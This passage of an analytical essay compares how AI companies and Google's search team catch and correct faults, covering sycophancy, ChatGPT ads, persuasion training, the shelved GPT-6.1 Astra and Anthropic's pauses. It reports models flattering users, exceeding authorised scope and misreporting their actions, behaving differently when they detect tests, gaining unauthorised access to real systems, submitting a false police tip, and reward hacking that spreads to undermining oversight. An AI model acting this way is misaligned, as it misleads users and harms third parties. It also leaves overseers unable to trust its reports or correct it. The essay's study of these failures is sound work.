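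Users may prefer a version, or return to it more often, because it solves their problems or because it praises them, and the test measures only the combined effect. Suppose one update improves ChatGPT's tax advice, another makes it praise everyone's business plans, and each raises the share of people who return the following week from 40 to 45 per cent. Testing ten million people instead of ten thousand would make the five-point gain more certain, but would not show why more people returned.

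Splitting total usage into parts, as Microsoft's analysts did at Bing, would not work for a chatbot, because flattery could increase the number of users, the number of visits and the length of each conversation. An A/B test also measures only the difference between two versions, so if both flatter people equally, it would not detect the flattery, however much harm it does.

To find flattery, a company needs a judgement from someone the chatbot hasn't flattered. It could give the model business plans with known flaws and have independent readers check whether the replies mention them. It could also describe the same quarrel from each person's side and see whether the model always supports whoever is asking. These checks are fairly cheap, but acting on the results may reduce revenue. If flattery really had raised the return rate from 40 to 45 per cent, the correction would look like a failure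 in the next A/B test, and a manager with a target for daily users would have to release the correction despite that result.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, once said that the company had "no active plans to pursue advertising", as quoted in Search Engine Land's *OpenAI has no immediate plans for ChatGPT advertising*. On 16 January 2026 the company announced a US test of ads for adults on ChatGPT's free version or its $8-a-month Go subscription. The test began in the second week of February. OpenAI opened a self-service system for advertisers in May and extended the ads to free users worldwide on 22 June, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI 决定靠卖广告养 AI* (2026).

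OpenAI needed more revenue. In 2025 it spent $34 billion and took in $13.1 billion, according to audited accounts that Ed Zitron obtained and TMTPost cites. In the first quarter of 2026, it lost $3.7 billion from operations on revenue of $5.7 billion. Both OpenAI and Anthropic filed confidentially in June to go public, which gives them another reason to show growth.

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that ads would be clearly labelled and would not influence answers. It said it would not sell users' data to advertisers or show ads near subjects such as health, mental health and politics. It also said that it does not "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

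The promise about answers resembles Google's promise that advertisers cannot buy a better ranking, and it has the same limitation: pressure for growth can affect a product without any advertiser asking for a favour, as the 2019 Google emails showed. The promise about time goes further than Google's. But OpenAI also had an internal goal of raising daily active users, which a company can pursue without setting a goal for minutes of use. Someone who visits every morning sees more ads over a month than someone who visits once a week, even if each visit is short.

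OpenAI's current rules exclude ads from conversations about mental health, which weakens the worry that advertising rewards the company for prolonging them. A lonely person who talks about depression for hours should see no ads, so the conversation costs the company money without directly earning any. Advertising pays most when people talk about things they might buy. The greater temptation is therefore to keep people in the habit of visiting and to suggest new, commercial topics. For example, after helping someone plan a dinner, ChatGPT could offer to recommend a set of pans. The user might welcome the offer, and no advertiser would have influenced the answer, but the offer would still create a place for an ad.

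SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years on how models are built and priced, resigned on 9 February. In a New York Times essay, reprinted as DT Next's *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made*, she writes that she does not consider ads immoral and expects the first ones to follow OpenAI's principles. She worries that later ones won't, because advertising gives the company strong reasons to override its own rules. Facebook made promises about privacy and user votes in its early years and gradually abandoned them as its advertising business grew. Hitzig also thinks ads in ChatGPT could be unusually manipulative, since people have told it about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, believing it had no hidden motive.

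Her comparison with Facebook shows how such promises can fail, but it is one case, and OpenAI's ads were only days old when she wrote. She also says that OpenAI reportedly already optimises for daily users, "likely" by making the model more flattering. The reported target for daily users supports the claim that OpenAI optimises for them. But the evidence about the April 2025 release suggests that OpenAI accepted flattery because its metrics were good, not that it encouraged flattery on purpose.

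Hitzig proposes three alternatives to relying on OpenAI's promises. Businesses that use AI to replace expensive labour could pay a surcharge that funds free access for everyone else. An independent board could make binding decisions about how conversations are used for advertising. A cooperative with a legal duty to users could control their data. Only the surcharge would reduce the need for advertising revenue. A board that governed data might not be able to stop OpenAI from making ChatGPT more habit-forming.

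*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, suggests that regulators should require independent audits and a strict separation between the staff who optimise ads and those who align the model. Separation would help protect individual answers, but it would do less to limit the effect of growth targets, which executives can give to both groups.

### Anthropic's case for staying free of ads

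Anthropic published its opposite policy on 4 February, five days before Hitzig resigned. *Claude is a space to think* argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would encourage the company to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, even though the most useful conversation might be a short one. In its example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads would explore causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell.

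Anthropic adds that it does not yet fully understand how models turn goals into behaviour, so an advertising goal could have unpredictable effects. This argument fits the evidence on training better than the simple worry that advertisers would pay for favourable answers, since models have learned to flatter people without being told to.

Anthropic's policy against ads costs it less than the same policy would cost OpenAI. Anthropic says that it concentrates on businesses and developers and earns its revenue from business contracts and paid subscriptions. TMTPost cites figures from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, showing that Anthropic had 41 per cent of business AI subscriptions in the second quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI. Hitzig notes that Claude has a small fraction of ChatGPT's users, so it has fewer people to show ads to. The policy also gives Anthropic a selling point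 just as its main competitor introduces ads.

A commercial advantage doesn't make the argument wrong, and it may make the policy more durable, because breaking a well-advertised promise would be embarrassing. But Anthropic overstates its case when it writes that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer". Anthropic still wants free users to subscribe and subscribers to renew, and people may renew because they enjoy being flattered. The company also leaves room to change the policy, promising only to explain its reasons if it does.

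### Which prices reward long conversations?

Suppose a chatbot costs a company 1 cent per message to run. If a customer sends 100 more messages than usual this month, the company spends an extra $1. How much it earns from those messages depends on how it charges.

| Source of revenue | Direct return on 100 extra messages | What the company wants most |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription of $20 a month | Nothing | The customer renews |
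| Business contract with a fixed fee per employee | Nothing | The employer renews and adds employees |
| Usage-based price of 3 cents per message | $3 | The customer sends more work |
| Advertising | More than $1 if ads bring in over 1 cent per message | The user returns and discusses things to buy |

A flat subscription gives the company a reason to keep conversations short, provided that short conversations don't lead people to cancel. If longer conversations cost the company an extra $1 per $20 subscription, the dollar is worth spending if it raises the chance of renewal by at least five percentage points, since 5 per cent of $20 is $1. Subscriptions are therefore safer than ads when the concern is long conversations, but they give little protection against flattery. A chatbot can praise a user's novel in one sentence, at almost no cost, and the user may renew because they enjoyed the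 praise.

Usage-based pricing links output length to revenue most directly. A coding agent that needs three attempts at a task may earn the seller three times as much as one that succeeds on the first. The seller could profit from this for a while, as Google could have profited from searches that people had to repeat. But a business can see the cost of each finished task on its bill and compare suppliers, so customers notice this fault and mind it. Outsiders are also beginning to check for it. According to InternetUA, Gray Swan's tracker includes a test for producing more text than a task needs.

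In a business contract, the person who pays often isn't the person who uses the model. That can speed a correction, because an employer cares whether the software works and doesn't enjoy the compliments it gives staff. Employers are also better than individuals at running trials and reading the results. Their advantage is smaller when the work has no clear test. A manager who asks the model to review a strategy and receives a flattering review may also be the person who decides whether to renew the contract.

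Free ChatGPT users can turn off ads if they accept fewer free messages each day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*. In effect, users get extra messages in exchange for seeing ads, which is closer to usage-based pricing than to a subscription. Ads can make heavy free users profitable when they would otherwise only be an expense unless they later subscribed. Advertising therefore weakens a financial reason to keep free conversations short.

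### When customers profit from deception

All these arrangements assume that the harm falls on someone whose decisions affect the company's revenue. But a business can also use a model to persuade other people. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tests what happens when developers train models to win over an audience. The title refers to an essay in which the god Moloch symbolizes competition that leads everyone to sacrifice something they value.

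El and Zou had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories, with instructions to stay truthful. Each model wrote two versions of each text. Another model, GPT-4o mini, simulated 20 people with different biographies, who each commented on both versions and chose one.

The researchers then trained each model to imitate the versions that most of the audience had chosen. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience members thought. They used 1,024 items per job for training and another 1,024 for testing. GPT-4o checked the results for false claims and other problems.

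The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean that the trained model did no better or worse than its untrained version.

| Job and model | Win rate after training | Messages with false claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
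| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another raised the number of deaths in a bombing from at least 78 to 80. Populist language in campaign statements increased from 27 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 per cent for Llama.

The abstract makes the effect sound larger and neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the figures come from different training methods, and the "sales" are wins in simulated comparisons. The 14 per cent rise is an increase in Llama's rate of deceptive pitches from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent, or about three more per thousand. In two of GPT-4o's three checks, the rate was exactly the same before and after training. Qwen's result on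 social media is much stronger, since false claims nearly tripled in every check.

The simulated audience limits the conclusions further. When El and Zou described the audience by age, education and income instead of by biography, training still improved the win rates, and misleading sales claims and populism still rose on average. False claims in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The researchers acknowledge that real people also know things from outside the conversation and can punish a lie.

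The researchers compared one result with human judgement. People who read pairs of pitches from the trained and untrained Llama preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, which closely matches the simulation. This supports the gain in persuasion but does not show that false claims caused it. They probably contributed little, because GPT-4o detected a false claim in only 2.6 per cent of the trained Llama's sales pitches. Even if all of those pitches had won, replacing them with honest pitches that lost would have lowered the win rate only from 55.9 to 53.3 per cent.

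A company could therefore remove the false claims it can detect and keep most of the benefit. But the shop paying for the model may never ask it to, because the shop sees higher sales and the buyer discovers only later that the material isn't what was advertised. Consumer law forbids deceptive marketing, but a regulator has to find it before enforcing the law. The model's supplier could also refuse the job. OpenAI rejected El and Zou's election material when they tried to train a model through its service, but they found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract attention on social media.

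## Do AI safety teams resemble search-quality teams?

Two kinds of team at AI companies might resemble a search-quality team, which judges and improves unpaid search results. A model behaviour team sets and checks how a chatbot treats its users, including its tone and its willingness to disagree with them. A frontier safety team tests models for severe risks, such as helping with a cyberattack or escaping human control.

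Model behaviour teams resemble search-quality teams much more than frontier safety teams do. Both judge huge numbers of ordinary answers and can draw on the reactions of millions of users. Frontier safety teams look for rare disasters and cannot wait for users to report one. Yet at OpenAI, frontier safety had a more established role in release decisions. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI admitted that its review of model behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of the severe risks it tracked.

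### How Google decides to change search

When a Google engineer wants to change how search ranks pages, paid raters judge the results, according to Google's public account of its testing. Google has about 16,000 raters, hired through outside firms, who follow public guidelines of roughly 180 pages. They rate the quality of a page from "lowest" to "highest", and how well it meets the searcher's needs from "fails to meet" to "fully meets". A good hospital page about mumps would score well on quality but fail to meet the needs of someone who had searched for "measles symptoms".

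Raters also compare two sets of results side by side, one with the proposed change and one without. Google then runs a live experiment, which usually starts with 0.1 per cent of users. Finally, experienced engineers and data scientists review the data from all these tests and decide whether to launch the change. Google reported about 719,000 quality tests, 125,000 side-by-side comparisons, 17,000 live experiments and 4,800 launches for 2023.

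Google uses raters' scores to judge whether a change improved search results overall. The scores don't directly move individual pages up or down, so a website owner would gain almost nothing by winning over one rater. Raters also earn nothing extra when people search more or click on more advertisements. Their scores therefore give Google information that neither website owners nor the advertising team controls. The separation is incomplete, because Google has also trained some ranking models on the scores, as Judge Mehta noted in his 2025 remedies ruling.

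Ben Gomes told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that, in addition to using ratings, Google's researchers watch people search in laboratories, usually in several parts of the world, and ask them what was difficult. He said the staff's own ideas largely drove the redesign of search for phones, which began when phones were a small part of Google's traffic. Google's search staff could therefore act on their judgement before they had much data to support it, unlike the OpenAI testers who objected to the flattering GPT-4o.

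### The same machinery at AI companies

Most parts of Google's process have a counterpart in model behaviour work. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public documents that describe good behaviour, much as Google's rater guidelines describe good search results. OpenAI's "vibe checks" and A/B tests correspond to Google's ratings and live experiments.

Google's raters use its guidelines mainly to judge search results, while AI companies also use their behavior guidelines to train models. OpenAI lists agreement with the Model Spec among the things its reward signals measure. If the company misinterprets a rule, it may both train and test the model using that misinterpretation.

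Frontier safety teams have a more formal process. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a staff Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders then decide, and a board committee oversees them. Under the 2025 versions of Anthropic's equivalent policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide together.

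By November 2026, OpenAI had safeguards for three stages of a model's life. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff begin using a model, and protections against misuse and misalignment after release. An alignment test checks whether a model does what people want, including whether it is honest about its actions. OpenAI now requires a model to pass such tests before staff can use it, and monitors everything the model does, including its written reasoning.

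Search-quality teams have never needed this kind of internal check because a bad ranking formula does no harm until it is used to rank search results. A capable AI agent could do damage inside the company that built it.

Google DeepMind has the closest equivalent to Google's raters. Its 2025 Gemini model cards, published summaries of each model and its tests, describe safety tests run by people outside the development team. The developers receive general findings but not the test prompts, so they cannot train the model to pass them. A council reviews the results before release. The testers still work for Google, and the model cards do not show how often the testers have stopped a release.

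OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. They work from a secure space on its premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, according to its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Google's raters are outsiders too, but they judge search results and have no access to the company's decisions.

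### Point by point

| | Search-quality team | Model behaviour team | Frontier safety team |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distance from revenue** | Separate from advertising, though the two teams shared some goals in 2019 | Very close, because customers pay for the behaviour it shapes | Has no sales target, but a failed test can delay a product |
| **Control over its metric** | Outside raters follow public guidelines | The company uses similar signals to train and test the model | The company sets its own thresholds, and outsiders check some of the work |
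| **Power to block a launch** | Part of a routine review | OpenAI overruled testers in April 2025, then promised to let behaviour problems block a launch | Formal, and OpenAI used it in September 2026 |
| **Quality of the ground truth** | Fairly good, since a rater can read the page | Good for facts, poor for personal advice | Poor, since tests have to stand in for disasters |
| **Speed of feedback** | Days or weeks | Seconds for ratings, months or years for effects on people's lives | Quick for tests, but a rare failure may take years to appear |
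| **Ease of reversal** | Easy, by restoring the old ranking | Fairly easy if a good older model exists | Impossible if thieves already have the model |
| **Source of gaming** | Website owners | The trained model and users' own tastes | The trained model and people trying to misuse it |

Revenue is harder to separate from quality at an AI company than at Google. Google sells advertisements and gives away search results, so it can assign the two to different teams, although growth targets still put pressure on both. OpenAI's subscribers pay for the answers themselves, so a model behaviour team that makes ChatGPT less flattering is changing the product that other staff have to sell. Dividing the work between teams could not separate quality from revenue there. But an AI company could cheaply separate the people who judge a model from those who benefit when its use increases, as Google does with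 its raters.

The quality of the ground truth also varies within each kind of work. Google and a model behaviour team can both check an answer about the capital of France, one of the examples Gomes gave in court, against an atlas. There is no such reference for an answer about whether to leave a marriage, and even clinicians often disagreed about ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. Frontier safety staff have a different difficulty, because they have to infer from a test how a model would behave in a situation that may never have occurred.

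This makes it hard to defend a decision to block a model. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expects disputes over such decisions to be unavoidable, given the current state of risk assessment. He still wants governments to have the power to block models, because he does not trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work in the public interest.

Google's reviewers also get far more practice. If 1 per cent of Google's 4,800 annual launches are mistakes, they have 48 mistakes a year to learn from. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. At the same error rate, its reviewers would see one mistake every 20 years. Even if one update in five were a mistake, they would see only one a year. The counts are not strictly comparable, since many of Google's launches are tiny and each of OpenAI's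 updates combines many small changes. But combining changes makes it harder to work out which one caused a problem.

Teams in both fields can reverse a decision quickly, as OpenAI did when it rolled back GPT-4o. But a rollback works only if the company still controls the new model. If someone steals a model's weights, the company cannot get every copy back. Frontier safety therefore depends more on decisions made before a model exists, such as whether the company's security is good enough to begin training it.

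AI companies have one clear advantage over Google because they can retrain the system that games their reward. Google cannot rewrite other people's websites, so it has to persuade their owners to change them. Gomes told the court that Google offered a slight ranking boost to pages that worked well on phones and another to pages that loaded quickly. This gave owners who wanted to rise in the rankings a reason to make the web better.

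That advantage does not extend to users' tastes. Searchers rarely like spam, but if people prefer flattering answers, they will still prefer them after developers retrain the model to stop flattering, and they will reward flattery again in the next round of ratings.

### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to introduce in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to the Wall Street Journal report summarised in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

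*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests. One measured whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model went beyond its original task without asking for further directions. For example, an agent asked to tidy a folder might delete files elsewhere and not mention it.

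The decision is good evidence that safety tests can stop a product at OpenAI, because the company gave up a launch only weeks away. It is also a change from May 2025, when OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress.

OpenAI had become more cautious over the preceding summer. In early August it said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). After a security incident during a model evaluation affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation, monitoring and alignment training. It held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August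 under new requirements.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra's cyber capabilities underscored the growing risks. The incident gave OpenAI a real failure to learn from, as spam gives a search-quality team. The incident does not show how OpenAI would have acted on test results alone.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was also an easier decision than the one OpenAI faced over GPT-4o. Jain's team had measurements showing that the new model was worse than the old one, while the testers in 2025 only felt that something was off. OpenAI has promised to block launches based on qualitative warnings too, but the Astra decision did not test that promise.

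Customers would also have disliked GPT-6.1 Astra's faults once they noticed them, because businesses do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to hold the model back. Removing flattery, by contrast, can reduce use. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra on the market and GPT-6.2 Astra on the way, so giving up the launch did not leave it without a leading product for long.

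### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic acted at an earlier stage when, in November 2026, it delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security before training its next generation of models. He said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

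Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American competitors are rarely more than a few months apart. He announced it less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*) and said the company would extend it if necessary. Anthropic also paused some model launches. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that the company was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which may set it back more than the delay.

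The delay will probably do little to slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities, because research continues while pre-training waits. Lifland reports that the median effect in the AI Futures Project's model is only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic would get a postponement of two and a half days by slowing its research by about 6 per cent for six weeks.

Amodei and Lifland could both be right. A product that arrives six weeks late may lose customers to a competitor even if the company's research has barely slowed. Anthropic also gained the full six weeks for its stated purpose of improving security and alignment. The estimate of two to three days is therefore strong evidence that the delay was not a meaningful pause in AI progress, but weak evidence about whether it made the next model safer. To judge that, outsiders would need to know what standard Anthropic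 had set and whether it met that standard before training began.

Anthropic's other new measure may slow progress more. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research to improve future models' capabilities. The table gives the median delays that the two groups of forecasters expect if companies kept to such a rule throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research.

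| Forecast | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days) |
| AI Futures Project: AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 3.5 to 5 months (60–90 days) |
| Gould and Bostock: superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The estimate in the last row comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). It is not independent confirmation, because Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model. A waiting period can delay later milestones by more than its own length because it applies to each new AI model in turn. Gould and Bostock explain that the delay is no longer than this because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly less capable.

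Neither of these measures shows that Anthropic's safety staff can overrule its managers. Amodei describes a decision by the company and does not say who proposed it or whether anyone objected. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI paused some of its work while Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough to continue without slowing down. By the end of November, Anthropic was delaying a model too. Its leaders may have learned something in between, but the safety staff's power depends so much on those leaders' judgement that it could weaken as quickly as it grew.

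Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes makes such sacrifices, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no choice. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of AI development.

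Competition for staff can also strengthen safety work. Amodei asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This gives safety staff some influence that does not depend on customers, because AI companies need to keep their best researchers. It works best for practices that outsiders can see, such as publishing a risk report, and less well for an unannounced decision to hold back a model.

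### Moving and closing teams

OpenAI has reorganised its safety and behaviour teams several times. In September 2025, TechCrunch reported that the company was moving its Model Behavior team, about 14 people, into the larger Post Training group. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff it was time to bring the team's work closer to core model development. Joanne Jang, the team's founder, left it to start a new research group within the company.

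Chen's reason is a good one, because flattery comes largely from training, and people who can only comment on a finished model have few ways to fix it. Google's ranking engineers also work on the product they are trying to improve, but raters outside their team judge whether they have succeeded. Moving the Model Behavior team could make corrections faster but its judgement less independent, because the group that trains a model has its own deadlines and hopes for the result. Whether the move did harm depends on who else could object to a release, which OpenAI has not made clear.

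OpenAI has also closed three teams with some connection to safety:

- It dissolved Superalignment, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. The company said it would spread the work across its research groups. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".
- It closed AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for very capable AI, in October 2024. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left the company, and other members moved to different teams.
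- It closed Mission Alignment, a small team that explained the company's mission to staff and the public, in February 2026, and described the change as routine in a fast-moving company.

None of these teams reviewed ordinary product launches, so their closure is weak evidence of whether OpenAI will stop a faulty model. The Safety Systems team, which does test models, survived and helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra. The closures are better evidence of how easily managers can cut long-term research and advice, since no product depends on that work and cutting it doesn't delay a launch. Leike's criticism carries some weight because he had led one of the teams, but he made it during a dispute with the company.

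### An early search-quality team?

An optimist could argue that AI companies have the same kind of review process as search companies, at an earlier stage. Google was founded in 1998 and did not publish its full rater guidelines until 2015. ChatGPT is only four years old, and OpenAI already has a public specification, tests models for sycophancy before launch and for alignment before internal use, and has outside assessors on its premises. If AI companies keep learning from their failures at this rate, their review process could soon be better than Google's was in its early years.

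A sceptic could answer that AI companies will not gain the conditions that made search correctable just by having more time. For more than two decades, Google's staff have worked on much the same question, whether a page helps the person who searched for it, and they have tested thousands of changes a year against the judgements of people who had no stake in the result. AI companies have to rewrite their tests as their models move from answering questions to acting for hours on their own. OpenAI expects its tests to sometimes lag behind what it learns from real use. The company also sells the behaviour it is trying to judge, and it always has close competitors.

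The optimist has the better argument about faults that customers dislike, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's habit of exceeding its instructions. Companies can measure these faults, and they lose money if they don't fix them. The sceptic is closer to the truth about severe risks, because frontier safety teams cannot get decades of feedback on disasters they are trying to prevent. These teams need stronger powers, and need them earlier, than search-quality teams do.

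Flattery falls between the two. A model behaviour team could have almost everything a search-quality team has, including independent raters, and still have to persuade managers to give up something users enjoy. A convincing test of its authority would be whether the company held back a model that its behaviour reviewers objected to, even though users preferred it and it passed every formal check. OpenAI faced this choice in April 2025 and released the model.

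## Does success against flattery tell us about failures that users cannot see?

OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o because its metrics looked good, admitted the mistake within days, and later trained a successor that flattered people about two-thirds less. If AI companies can correct a fault that scored well on their own metrics, perhaps they can correct worse ones in the same way. Flattery was in one respect harder to fix, because many users liked it and removing it risked losing some of them. Hardly anyone wants a model that breaks into other companies' computers, so a company that was willing to fix flattery should be even more willing to fix that.

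Companies have reduced some faults that are worse than flattery. Leading models once took harmful actions in fictional blackmail scenarios, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those tests. However, a follow-up study found agents failing in other ways, such as altering records. Coding models cheat less than they did in early 2025. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it did badly on alignment tests.

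But the correction of GPT-4o depended on more than OpenAI's willingness to make it. The failure was also visible and reversible, and it did damage more slowly than the company could respond. A severe failure might meet none of these conditions.

### Failures that nobody reports

GPT-4o users could read its flattery and show it to others. A model that behaves well in tests but differently elsewhere leaves no such visible evidence. The company sees good test results, and the people affected may not know that a model was involved.

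*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of right behaviour for the wrong reason. An agent in a video game was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Nobody could tell the difference until the coin was somewhere else. Similarly, a model that is honest and a model that is honest only when it expects a grader to check will give the same answers in any test that looks like one.

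Models can sometimes recognise a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, when tested on finding obscure information on the web, sometimes worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. In the experiment by peralice described earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less on one task when an added line mentioned measurement. A company that ran only the version with that line would have badly underestimated the cheating.

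Rare failures are hard to find even if a model behaves the same in tests as in real use. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in a million tasks. A test of 300,000 runs would have a 74 per cent chance of finding no failures, and a developer would need about three million clean runs to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below one in a million. If customers gave the model 100 million tasks a day, it would fail about 100 times a day.

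Some models have no outside users who could complain, so only their developer can notice their faults. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding, agent work and generating data, but that the company did not plan to release.

### Eighty-one days to report a false tip

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites, some belonging to government agencies, during tests and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the actions into four kinds, including running commands on a server through a basic software flaw and submitting sensitive forms. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

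In one case, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and submitted a tip, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) explains that the model's instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

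Anthropic told the police about its model's false homicide tip on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police then found the tip among the spam in the website's records and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip did little harm because nobody had acted on it. But a false tip from a model looks much like one from a person, so the police had no reason to trace it to Anthropic, and the correction depended entirely on the company checking its own records.

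In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed some transcripts, and in August staff gathering material for METR found a fourth case among them, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

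The larger search is good evidence that a company can find a hidden failure when it knows what trace to look for, such as a web address in a transcript that should not contain one. But the company has to rely heavily on its own models for such a search, because people reading one transcript a minute would have needed about 77 working years to read all 9.2 million. Finding the four known cases again was a useful check on Claude's reviewing, but four is a small number, and the first scan would have missed any fault that left no recognisable trace.

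Anthropic considers the misbehaviour in these incidents narrow. The models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done. They had also been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Those are reasons to think the incidents were less alarming than they sound, but Anthropic still took seven months to find a failure that the models had not tried to hide.

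| Failure | Who noticed | Time before discovery or disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Users | About two days |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 entering a real system, January 2026 | Anthropic, while preparing an outside review | About seven months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip, July 2026 | Anthropic | 81 days until it told the police |

### When cheating spreads

Failures that users cannot see may develop from familiar ones. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to cheat in production-style training. The researchers used reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable tests, and told the models about possible cheats. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated settings, for example by cooperating with malicious users, and some tried to undermine human oversight.

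According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable on these tasks. The model still learns to cheat, but doing so no longer breaks a rule, which probably explains why the cheating spreads less to other behaviour. The remedy leaves the faulty reward in place but limits what the model learns from it.

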